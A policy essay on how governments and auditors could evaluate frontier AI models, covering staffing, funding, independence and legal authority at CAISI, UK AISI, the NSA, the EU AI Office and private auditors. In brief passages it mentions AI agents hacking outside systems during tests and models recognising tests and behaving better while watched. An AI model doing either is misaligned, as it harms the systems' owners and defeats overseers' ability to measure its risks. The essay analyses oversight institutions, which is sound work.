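Classified work adds a further delay because staff in the United States need a security clearance, which can take months to obtain. A new employee may have to wait for one before joining the most sensitive tests. Clearance also normally requires citizenship, which rules out many researchers who could do the technical work. CAISI could limit the problem by having a small cleared team for weapons tests and leaving its other work open to staff without clearances. The Energy Department presumably already has cleared specialists who could help with the nuclear questions.

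CAISI also has to persuade people to stay. ABC News reports that people have left and that there is no permanent director. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) notes that the last one resigned in July after three months. A researcher who could take a secure and much better-paid job elsewhere has reason to hesitate if nobody can say who will run CAISI next year or how much money it will have.

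### How fast UK AISI grew

UK AISI's history is the best available guide to how long a government needs to build a testing team. The institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which called itself "a start-up inside government" in its *First progress report* (September 2023). By its second report, the Taskforce had tripled its research team, according to techUK (2024). UK AISI took over from the Taskforce in November 2023.

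In February 2024 the AI Security Institute had 23 technical researchers and wanted 50 to 60 by the end of the year (Hogarth, 2024, *Third progress report*). In May, according to its *Fourth progress report*, it had more than 30 and was opening an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. In August 2025 it had about 90 technical staff.

UK AISI thus added a net total of around two technical staff a month in early 2024 and about four a month from May 2024 to August 2025. If it grew steadily over the second period, it had just under 60 technical staff at the end of 2024 and met its target.

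The UK AI Security Institute produced useful work long before it was fully staffed. It had about 23 technical researchers when it first tested a model before release, and about 30 during its broader exercise in April 2024. It had at least three times as many when it published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. A new institution could therefore start light testing within a few months, but it would probably need about two years to build a team that could repeat deep tests on many models.

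If a government founded such a body in January 2027 and it grew as fast as UK AISI did, it would have about 30 technical staff in July 2027 and 90 in October 2028. If the time horizon of the best models on cyber tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, that horizon would grow about twentyfold between the founding and October 2028. Later staff would have to replace many of the tests that the first staff built.

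Most governments would struggle to match this pace. UK AISI inherited the Taskforce's staff, began with £100 million and had support from the prime minister's office. London already had a large pool of AI researchers, many of them at Google DeepMind. However, a body founded now could use Inspect and other free tools, and hire people with several years' experience of testing frontier models, which very few people had in 2023.

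CAISI's appropriation suggests that it has about 28 technical staff. If it added four a month, it would need about 20 months to fill the roughly 110 posts in IFP's two testing workstreams, so it couldn't spend all of an $84 million budget well in the first year. It could spend some of the money sooner on contracts with private evaluators, but they would draw on the same few hundred specialists.

Keeping people may matter as much as finding them. Kratsios told the House hearing that he wants talented people to do "tours of duty" at CAISI. This could attract researchers who wouldn't leave industry for good, and they would bring recent knowledge of how developers work. But if each tour lasted two years, a team of 100 would lose about four people a month. To stay the same size, CAISI would have to hire as fast as UK AISI's technical team grew in its best period. Four-year tours would halve the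 number of replacements needed each month.

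## Independence, and the power to act on results

A well-staffed evaluator achieves little if others can buy, suppress or ignore its findings. How easily they can depends on who pays the evaluator, who can overrule it, who decides what it publishes and what happens after a bad result.

### Who pays

A company that pays for its own evaluation can choose a different evaluator next time. The evaluator therefore has a reason to be lenient, even if nobody at the company asks it to be.

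The best-known example comes from accounting. Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the American energy company Enron. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Meanwhile, Enron was using partnerships run by its own finance chief to hide debts and losses. Andersen's partners knew that some of the accounting was risky. In February 2001 they discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees could reach $100 million a year, and kept it. When one of Andersen's in-house specialists objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off the account. That November Enron cut its reported profits since 1997 by nearly $600 million, and in December it went bankrupt. Andersen collapsed the next year, after a jury convicted it of obstructing justice over the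 destruction of Enron documents. (The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.)

The threat to Andersen's independence was how much it would lose if Enron left. Its audit fee didn't depend on a favourable opinion, so a ban on fees tied to results would not have helped. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. It also created a board, funded by a compulsory fee on listed companies, to inspect auditors. Companies still choose and pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the authority to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

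Philanthropy and payments from developers currently fund AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues warn that competition for developers' contracts could turn audits into "rubber stamping". One alternative they list is a levy on the whole industry, with an independent body assigning the work. If the leading developers had combined revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, more than the $84 million that IFP thinks a fully equipped CAISI needs. A developer couldn't punish a strict evaluator by withholding payment, though the industry could still lobby for a lower levy.

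Insurers could also pay. Brundage and colleagues think this option deserves attention because an insurer that has to cover the cost of an accident wants an accurate estimate of the risk. But the insurer has no financial reason to care about damage above the policy's limit. If a policy covers $1 billion of damage, the insurer loses the same amount whether the worst accident costs $2 billion or $200 billion. Some insurers have also asked governments to let them exclude AI risks altogether.

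Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one of these models, because there is so little evidence about how they work. An experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat is encouraging. Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The organisers randomly assigned auditors to other factories and paid those auditors from a central fund. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The organisers also checked the assigned auditors' work, so the change in who paid may explain only part of the improvement.

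Changing who pays evaluators would still leave them dependent on developers for access to models. METR felt this pressure even in its unpaid investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. A levy would therefore do more good if evaluators also had a legal right of access.

A government evaluator needs the support of politicians rather than the developers' money, and those politicians can replace its leaders and tell it what to work on.

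### CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in four months. The administration hired the first, Collin Burns, in April and fired him within days, ABC News reported. According to Washington Post sources cited by Сизов (2026) in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку*, officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which the administration was in dispute. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall left in July, and no reason became public. NIST director Arvind Raman then also became acting head of CAISI, according to Bennet.

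CAISI also stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The halt was apparently recent, since NIST had published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July. Later came the new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI.)

Two former officials told the Associated Press in November that CAISI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (ABC News carried the report). Both spoke anonymously, and the White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISI, so the details remain unclear.

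Critics worry that the White House could politicise decisions on matters such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that officials could soften or suppress findings to please technology companies. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make policy on these matters. Others reply that being closer to the president could give CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

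The reply has some merit. Backing from the prime minister's office helped UK AISI's predecessor grow quickly. OpenAI has also proposed that CAISI's director report to the commerce secretary or another senior cabinet-level official. But that would be a formal line of authority, so Congress would know whom to question. When the authority is informal, outsiders may never learn who asked for a change to a report. No public evidence shows that anyone has altered a CAISI finding, but outsiders would be unlikely to notice while CAISI publishes nothing. By early November, closeness to the White House had also not visibly brought CAISI more money or a permanent director.

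### Executive Order 14409

In June the president gave the leading role in testing models' cyber abilities to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence and protects classified government networks. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, doesn't mention CAISI by name and gives its parent agency, NIST, only a consulting role.

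The process has three steps. First, the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The NSA's director then decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Finally, the developer of such a model can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose these partners. So the 30 days end when the partners get the model, which may be well before the public does.

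The whole process is voluntary and covers only cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the process could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if the review is too short. The order provided no new money. The more sensitive information about models the government collects, the more attractive its systems become to hackers.

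The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. If the NSA set the threshold too high, a dangerous model could go undesignated without anyone outside the government knowing. The NSA has to consult other officials, but they all work for the same president.

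The NSA is also a likely user of these models. Three days after signing the order, Trump directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. An agency that wants to use a powerful model has some reason to judge its risks leniently, or to withhold what it learns about the model's abilities.

There are good arguments for involving the NSA. It knows more about cyberattack than most bodies that could do the job, and it has intelligence about what real attackers can do. Classifying the tasks also stops developers from training their models on them. But none of these arguments requires one agency to both set the threshold and apply it. The Federation suggests that federally funded research centres check the assessments, while government agencies keep the final decision.

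### Who decides what the public learns

The administration finished its framework for the voluntary tests by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026) and on 13 October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). Conner noted that outsiders didn't know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question matters a great deal to UK AISI, which had temporarily lost access to new American models in September at the White House's request.

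By the autumn, neither the rules for the government's cyber tests nor any new CAISI results were public. Dangerous test questions need to stay secret, but that hardly justifies hiding the procedure for choosing trusted partners. The US road safety agency, by contrast, publishes its crash test results.

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026, according to WGLT's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). From 2028 the law will require large frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year. Under the act, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must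 describe and justify what it removed as far as those concerns allow.

The auditor can read the unredacted versions of all the other documents the developer publishes under the law, so it can check whether those redactions were justified. Nobody has that role for the audit report itself. The developer redacts the report after the auditor has finished, and the law entitles the state's attorney general only to the redacted version. A developer could therefore remove an embarrassing passage by claiming it is a trade secret, and the attorney general might have no easy way to tell.

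Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, sees the same weakness in a federal scheme OpenAI proposed in June, which would also let developers write their own safety reports and choose the redactions. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, suggests that developers file a complete, confidential version with a regulator, and that someone be assigned to settle disputes over redactions. This would protect genuine secrets with few drawbacks and fit easily into the Illinois law.

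### UK AISI has to persuade

UK AISI can't block a release or force a developer to hand over a model. After a bad result, it can tell the developer, advise ministers and publish.

Evaluators can often persuade developers to act on results, and developers have fixed weaknesses that UK AISI and SecureBio found. But such fixes are a small burden for a developer compared with delaying or cancelling a release. If UK AISI had thought GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber safeguards too weak for release, it could have said so but could not have stopped the release.

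Developers may share early models and internal results more freely with UK AISI because it can't use them to stop a launch, which is an argument for keeping it that way. The argument is weaker where the law gives the evaluator a right of access, because developers then have to cooperate anyway.

### The order against Anthropic

The American government showed in June 2026 that it could take a model off the market. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's own staff (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic switched both models off for all customers to make sure it complied, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The department lifted the ban at the end of the month,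 after Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans.

The government published neither the order nor its reasons. Anthropic said the concern was reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and it called these bypasses minor and common to other companies' models. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that the most likely legal basis is a 2018 law that lets the department tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. Officials have often used such letters to restrict chip sales to China, but never so broadly.

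Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release.

The left-leaning Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, even though Executive Order 14409 says it does not authorise licensing. On the right, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also calls the system "de facto involuntary licensing" and complains that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company has to do to get approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system arbitrary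 and notes that Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but not in this way.

The critics overstate their legal case. No general rule forbids a company to release a model without permission, and another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no basis in statute. But the practical effect for the strongest American models is close to licensing. OpenAI waited for clearance soon after it saw the government force a rival's models offline, and other companies will have noticed.

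The system has no known connection to test results. A company applying for an ordinary licence can find out which tests it has to pass, read the reasons for a refusal and appeal. Here it is unclear whether any CAISI or NSA evaluation led to the ban or to its end. The secrecy also makes favouritism hard to rule out. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the Defense Department when the order came. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action may have been legitimate, but points out that a president could use the same powers to hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own.

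### The European Union's powers

The European Commission's AI Office has the clearest legal powers of any body that might test frontier models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) lists them. Since 2 August the office can demand documents and access to models, and require a developer to correct a problem or reduce a risk. In serious cases it can ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Refusing access can itself lead to a fine, so a developer can't simply decline a test, as it can with UK AISI.

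These powers don't require a model to pass a test before release, so the office may be investigating a model that millions of people already use. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates developers' risk management, thinks the first three to six months of enforcement will probably set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Touzet wants the office to concentrate its small staff on the few developers with the most capable models.

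The Commission may soon use its powers for the first time. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month because their agents had hacked outside systems during tests. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing, so the investigations could be decided on that question before the Commission examines the models.

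The AI Office also faces political pressure. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price". The commissioners who oversee the AI Office also have to consider trade with the United States, and a large fine for OpenAI or Anthropic would test their independence.

The EU's Code of Practice also requires signatories to have independent evaluators test their models, including after release, if they can find qualified ones. Signing is voluntary, but Brundage and colleagues say a company that signs is presumed to comply with the AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. Meta has not, and Brundage and colleagues found no Chinese signatories as of early 2026.

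The condition about qualified evaluators could weaken the duty considerably. Qualified evaluators are so scarce that a smaller developer could truthfully report that it found none. The Code also leaves companies to find their own evaluators, which preserves the conflict of interest that ruined Andersen.

### Illinois's annual audit

SB 315 takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls the audit requirement the first of its kind, with no equivalent in California's or New York's laws. The requirement applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations.

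The Illinois law deals with part of the payment problem. The developer pays the auditor but can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The developer still chooses the auditor and can replace a strict one the following year. Khan, discussing the similar audits in OpenAI's proposal, suggests making companies change auditors regularly or having someone else select them, but the Illinois law does neither.

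The audit is also narrower than an evaluation. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, including by following its own safety framework, but doesn't have to test whether the model can, for example, help someone make a biological weapon. A company with an undemanding framework could therefore pass the audit while selling a dangerous model.

Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies the audit rule covers, those with $500 million in revenue, and it is trivial for the leading developers. A published finding that a company broke its own safety rules would probably worry its investors and customers more than the fine.

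Congress could also override the law before the first audit. OpenAI's proposal would replace state rules on frontier safety with federal ones. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working tests, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could function.

### When the evaluator runs out of time

OpenAI's proposed federal rules would require the most capable models to go through a CAISI evaluation before public release, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. CAISI would have to finish within a period fixed by law, and it could recommend changes but not block the release. If it didn't finish in time, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would constrain developers only in proportion to CAISI's capacity, and least when CAISI was busiest.

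This can be tested with the earlier example, in which six teams could just complete a year's deep tests of twenty models. That works only if the models arrive at regular intervals, which they don't. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all came out on 22 September 2026. Suppose three models reach CAISI on the same day, the legal limit is 30 days, and each model needs five studies that each keep one team busy for three weeks. After three weeks, the six teams have finished all five studies of the first model and one study of the second. They can't finish another round before the deadline. The result then depends on what the law says about missed deadlines:

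| Rule for a missed deadline | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic permission to release | Fully tested | Released with one risk tested | Released untested |
| One extension of 30 days | Fully tested | Fully tested after six weeks | Released with two risks tested |
| No release until testing ends | Fully tested | Fully tested after six weeks | Fully tested after nine weeks |

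Khan is therefore right about OpenAI's proposal, even for an evaluator with enough staff for an average year. To test all three models within 30 days, CAISI would need 15 teams, most of which would have little to do in quiet months. It could instead start with light tests, at the risk of missing something.

But the claim doesn't hold for every mandatory evaluation. If a model can't go on sale until testing ends, a staff shortage delays releases rather than letting untested models through. Anthropic has proposed a system closer to this, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that fails. Companies and politicians might then press the evaluator to hurry, and it might respond with shallower tests. Khan suggests a time-limited extension as a compromise. In the example, a 30-day extension gives the second model's evaluation time to finish but ends three days before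 the third model's would.

Automatic permission also rewards bad behaviour. A developer that expected a poor result could submit its model when the evaluator was busy, or supply a faulty connection and wait for the time limit to expire. Lawmakers could prevent the second tactic by starting the time limit only when the evaluator has working access.

Under OpenAI's plan, even if the evaluation finished on time, a developer could receive a damning result, publish it with a response and release the model the same day. The developer would still risk its reputation, and lawsuits if the model caused severe harm. Khan thinks this arrangement is workable for most risks but not for catastrophes, because neither disclosure nor a lawsuit can undo one.

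An authority that can act after release, as the AI Office can, depends less on the deadline because it can order a fix or ask for a recall whenever the evaluator finishes. That works for a closed model, which its developer can switch off in an hour, as Anthropic did in June. But people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep using it whatever the developer does, so an evaluator has to finish before the weights are released.

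## Which bodies could take on the work

Frontier evaluation needs access, computing power, sound and safe tests, staff, independence and authority, and no existing body has all of them. The AI Office can demand access to a model but is not known to have tested one. METR has years of testing experience but can access unreleased models only when developers agree.

Seven kinds of body have supporters. One is the federally funded research and development center (FFRDC), a research organisation that a contractor runs for a government sponsor, as the California Institute of Technology runs the Jet Propulsion Laboratory for NASA. The table shows how existing bodies stood in December 2026 and how the proposed ones would probably compare.

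| Candidate | Access | Computing | Sound and safe tests | Staff | Independence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged national institute | Good, but only by agreement in the US and UK | Affordable on a full budget | Strong at UK AISI; mostly unpublished at CAISI | Slow to hire, low pay | From developers, but not from politicians | Advice only |
| Security agency (NSA) | Voluntary, for up to 30 days | Probably ample | Cyberattack only | Cleared cyber experts | Sets its own threshold; likely to use the models | Can designate a model, not block it |
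| FFRDC, existing or new | Through its sponsor | Depends on its budget | Existing centres strongest on cyber and defence | Better pay than the civil service | Takes no money from developers; depends on its sponsor | None of its own |
| Regulator with contractors (AI Office) | Legal right, backed by fines | Could buy it | No known tests yet | Over 40 in the safety unit, plus contractors | From developers, but open to trade pressure | The strongest |
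| Supervised private auditors | Whatever the contract or the law allows | Often supplied by the developer | Strong on scheming, biology and autonomy | Skilled but few | Weak while developers choose and pay | None over developers |
| International consortium | Depends on developers' home governments | Members could pool it | Shared methods so far | On loan from members | Hard for one government to silence | None without a treaty |
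| Developers, checked by outsiders | The fullest | The most | The most tests, with some serious accidents | The most and best paid | The weakest | Full control of release |

### An enlarged national institute

IFP argues for enlarging CAISI because the government needs answers that the market won't supply, such as how capable an open-weight model must be before it poses an unacceptable biological risk, and whether foreign models contain backdoors that make them unsafe in critical infrastructure. Few private customers would pay to find out. IFP adds that $84 million is about the price of one F-35 fighter. It also calculates that the United States would have to spend $850 million a year to match Britain's spending on UK AISI as a share of the government budget. The comparison with Britain exaggerates the gap, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government pays.

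CAISI's weak points are independence and authority. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) described reports in June that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing on the capabilities of leading models. The Kimi K3 assessment came out the following month, so any such order had exceptions.

Supporters of CAISI can reply that Congress could protect it by law. Giving the director a fixed term may not be enough. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that neutral oversight by independent agencies will be significantly eroded by recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Slaughter*, which concerned the president's power to dismiss those agencies' leaders. A legal duty to publish results by a set date would be harder for a president to evade, because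 a missing report is easy to notice.

IFP also supports the EPIC Act, a bill to create a NIST Foundation through which companies and philanthropies could fund fellowships and joint projects. This could ease the hiring problem. But CAISI's main advantage over private auditors is that developers don't fund it, so the foundation would have to keep developers' money away from the testing teams.

Government crash tests show that an institute can be useful without the power to stop a sale. The US road safety agency buys cars from dealers, pays laboratories to crash them and publishes star ratings, which give manufacturers a reason to build safer cars. An AI institute could likewise test any model the public can use or download, without asking permission. But an AI model, unlike a car, can recognise a test and behave better during it. Crash ratings work partly because they help buyers protect themselves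 and their families. A model that is good at cyberattacks mostly endangers people who never chose to use it, so a bad rating would put less pressure on its developer.

### A security agency

The NSA's deputy director wants access to "all" AI models, according to DiMolfetta (2026). The agency already has cyber expertise, intelligence about attackers and secure places to test models, all of which a civilian institute would need years to acquire.

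The NSA's role under Executive Order 14409 covers only cyberattacks, and the agency both sets the threshold for a dangerous model and applies it. It also works in secret, and the deputy director didn't say which companies were taking part in the voluntary tests. Foreign developers are unlikely to give an American spy agency their unreleased models, and foreign governments may not trust its judgment of American ones.

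Outsiders with security clearances could check the NSA's work without making it public, which would address the worry about errors. Their checks would not help with biology or loss of control, so the NSA is a good candidate for only one part of the work.

### Existing research centres or a new national laboratory

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists proposed four federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) as outside checkers for the NSA's process: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. The centers already work with the agencies involved, and their agreements with sponsors restrict outside work, so they don't depend on funding from the developers whose models they would assess.

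An extra assessor adds cost and delay. The Federation of American Scientists considers this manageable because the centres already have defence contracts, secure buildings and technical staff. This argument is convincing for cyber tests. But the centres' defence sponsors, who also want to use the models, could influence the centres.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* proposes a more ambitious plan, a new FFRDC for the Commerce Department. Pay is a large part of the case for it. New PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum for most government workers, and senior researchers earn at least five times that maximum. An FFRDC isn't bound by federal hiring rules. It could also offer researchers the freedom to publish, which already draws some from industry to universities for much lower salaries.

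A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. The proposal's comparison for the full version is the Software Engineering Institute, which has about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million, or about $186,000 per person. IFP allows roughly twice that for a technical post at CAISI. At IFP's rate, $130 million would pay for about 370 people and leave nothing for computing. A laboratory that competed for AI researchers on that budget would therefore be much smaller than the comparison suggests, though still larger than UK AISI.

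The same organisation recommends the Software Engineering Institute as a checker in one proposal and finds it inadequate in another. The two positions are compatible because the institute works mainly for the Defense Department, which suits it to checking a cyber benchmark but not to evaluating frontier models for every major risk.

The main drawback of a new laboratory is how long it would take to set up. A Homeland Security FFRDC took roughly 12 to 18 months from public notice to full operation, and the National Cybersecurity FFRDC took 17 months from notice to contract alone. If the best models' time horizon on cyber tasks kept doubling every 4.7 months, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. The Commerce Department must also show that it has enough expertise to judge the laboratory's work. In practice that expertise would have to come from CAISI, so the laboratory can't replace a competent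 CAISI.

Supporters can reply that the prototype could start producing results while the larger laboratory grew. They would still need to avoid problems that other FFRDCs have had, including mission creep, micromanagement by sponsors and contracts renewed with too little scrutiny of the alternatives.

### A regulator that hires contractors

A regulator such as the AI Office already has legal power and can buy technical skill. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate models on its behalf. An office with few testers could therefore use METR's or SecureBio's methods on the models of a developer that would never have invited either group. It might also be able to contract specialists it can't hire because they aren't EU citizens.

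The AI Office has stronger authority and better access than any other candidate, but the worst testing record. If it can't tell a good test from a bad one, it may pay contractors for a bad one. Many potential contractors also work with the companies the office supervises. Apollo, for example, would have an obvious conflict of interest if the Commission hired it to investigate OpenAI.

The US road safety agency also relies on contractors, but it can tell a laboratory exactly how to crash a car, and nobody can write instructions that exact for finding a new jailbreak. The AI Office would therefore need perhaps a dozen experienced testers of its own to commission the work, challenge the results and repeat some of the tests. Its safety unit is large enough to include them.

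The United States has no comparable regulator. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). On 1 October, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican objection had blocked another Senate AI safety bill, from Senator Mark Warner. An American plan that depends on legal powers may therefore have to wait.

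### Private auditors and an "auditor of auditors"

Brundage and colleagues want private auditors, both for-profit and nonprofit, to do most of the checking. These auditors can pay more than governments and expand faster. Spreading the work among them also makes politically motivated investigations less likely, and CAISI's difficulties in 2026 have strengthened that argument. Product safety is a somewhat encouraging precedent. Testing laboratories multiplied as demand grew, and the mark of one of them, UL, appears on 22 billion products a year, though full participation often required regulation.

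A nonprofit supervisor, the "auditor of auditors", would stop standards from slipping by accrediting auditors, inspecting their work, and fining those that broke its rules or revoking their accreditation. It could also ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access. Governments would approve its standards, and several of them could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it. It would be modeled on the US board that has overseen company auditors since the Enron scandal.

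Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an audit at the lowest assurance level, AAL-1, would cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. On these figures, annual AAL-2 audits of five leading developers would cost at least $5 million. This is cheap compared with a fully equipped CAISI, but it wouldn't pay for a steady supply of harder tests.

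Auditors would find it difficult to stay independent, and the small number of developers makes this harder. In other fields, auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm that worked only for five developers and earned the same from each would get 20% of its fees from each one. It would need at least seven equal clients to stay under 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other kinds of client.

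The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a better option, a clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each company. Auditors then wouldn't need to please a developer to get their next job. The proposal's main flaw is that the fees are opt-in, so the least careful developers can stay out. A compulsory levy would fix this.

Several supporters of private auditing would benefit from it. Brundage founded AVERI, and his co-authors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce and the testing company UL Solutions. Working at these organizations also gives most of them relevant experience, so their stake in private auditing doesn't justify dismissing the proposal, but their claims about government testing deserve close scrutiny.

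The commercial interest is more obvious in Scale's *AI Is Moving at the Speed of Innovation* (2026), which calls outside evaluators the "backbone" of a national system. Under Scale's plan, the government would choose the risks and interpret the results, while evaluators such as Scale built and ran the tests. This is a sensible way to divide the work. Scale says the plan could start immediately, without new laws or agencies, but its own agreement with the government took 20 months to produce a first benchmark. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published their results on Kimi K3 a week after its release, although Scale had written in May that the United States couldn't assess a new Chinese model within days.

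### An international consortium or network

On 23 November 2026, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop within a year a framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also called for credible, independent ways to evaluate powerful AI systems. Countries could start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks.

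An international body would suit the many countries that have neither a frontier developer nor a testing institute but are still exposed to the risks. It would also be harder for one government to silence. Computing power might be easier to share than expertise. Participants in the Barbados summit proposed regional pools of chips, mainly to widen access to AI. Evaluators could also use these chips to test open-weight models.

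Access and authority are the obstacles. Closed models come mostly from American companies, and in September 2026 a White House request interrupted even UK AISI's access. A body open to every country also couldn't hold the most sensitive weapons tests, because some members might misuse them. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how weak an agreement can be even among willing participants. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed it on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common risk limits. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

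A smaller group could avoid some of these problems. The existing International Network could agree, without a treaty, on how to report a test and which institute tests which open-weight model. Verifying an agreement between the United States and China would be far harder. Brundage and colleagues think independent auditors could act as intermediaries, since rival governments are unlikely to give each other deep access. But such an agreement may require AAL-4 audits, which aren't yet possible.

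### Developers' own tests, checked by outsiders

Leaving evaluation to the developers, with outside auditors checking their controls, would change the least. Developers already have the staff, the computing power and the fullest access to their models, so outsiders wouldn't need to duplicate every test. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord on oversight. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company would set up internal controls, hire an outside auditor to assess them and create a board committee to review the results.

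European product rules work in a similar way. Brundage and colleagues describe how a manufacturer tests a product against common standards, keeps the records and takes legal responsibility for declaring it safe. An accredited outside body must also review high-risk products, and regulators make spot checks and can order recalls. The comparison fails because frontier AI has no equally settled standards to test against, so a developer can follow its own procedure fully and still miss the danger.

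Outside checks have to cover more than a token sample. Suppose developers run 100 studies in a year and five are badly wrong. Outsiders who repeat ten studies chosen at random have about a 42% chance of including at least one bad study, and repeating 20 raises the chance to about 68%. If each study takes a team three weeks to repeat, 20 would take 60 team-weeks, compared with 300 for all of them. Outsiders could do better by concentrating on surprising or borderline results, but they would still miss risks that no developer had thought to study.

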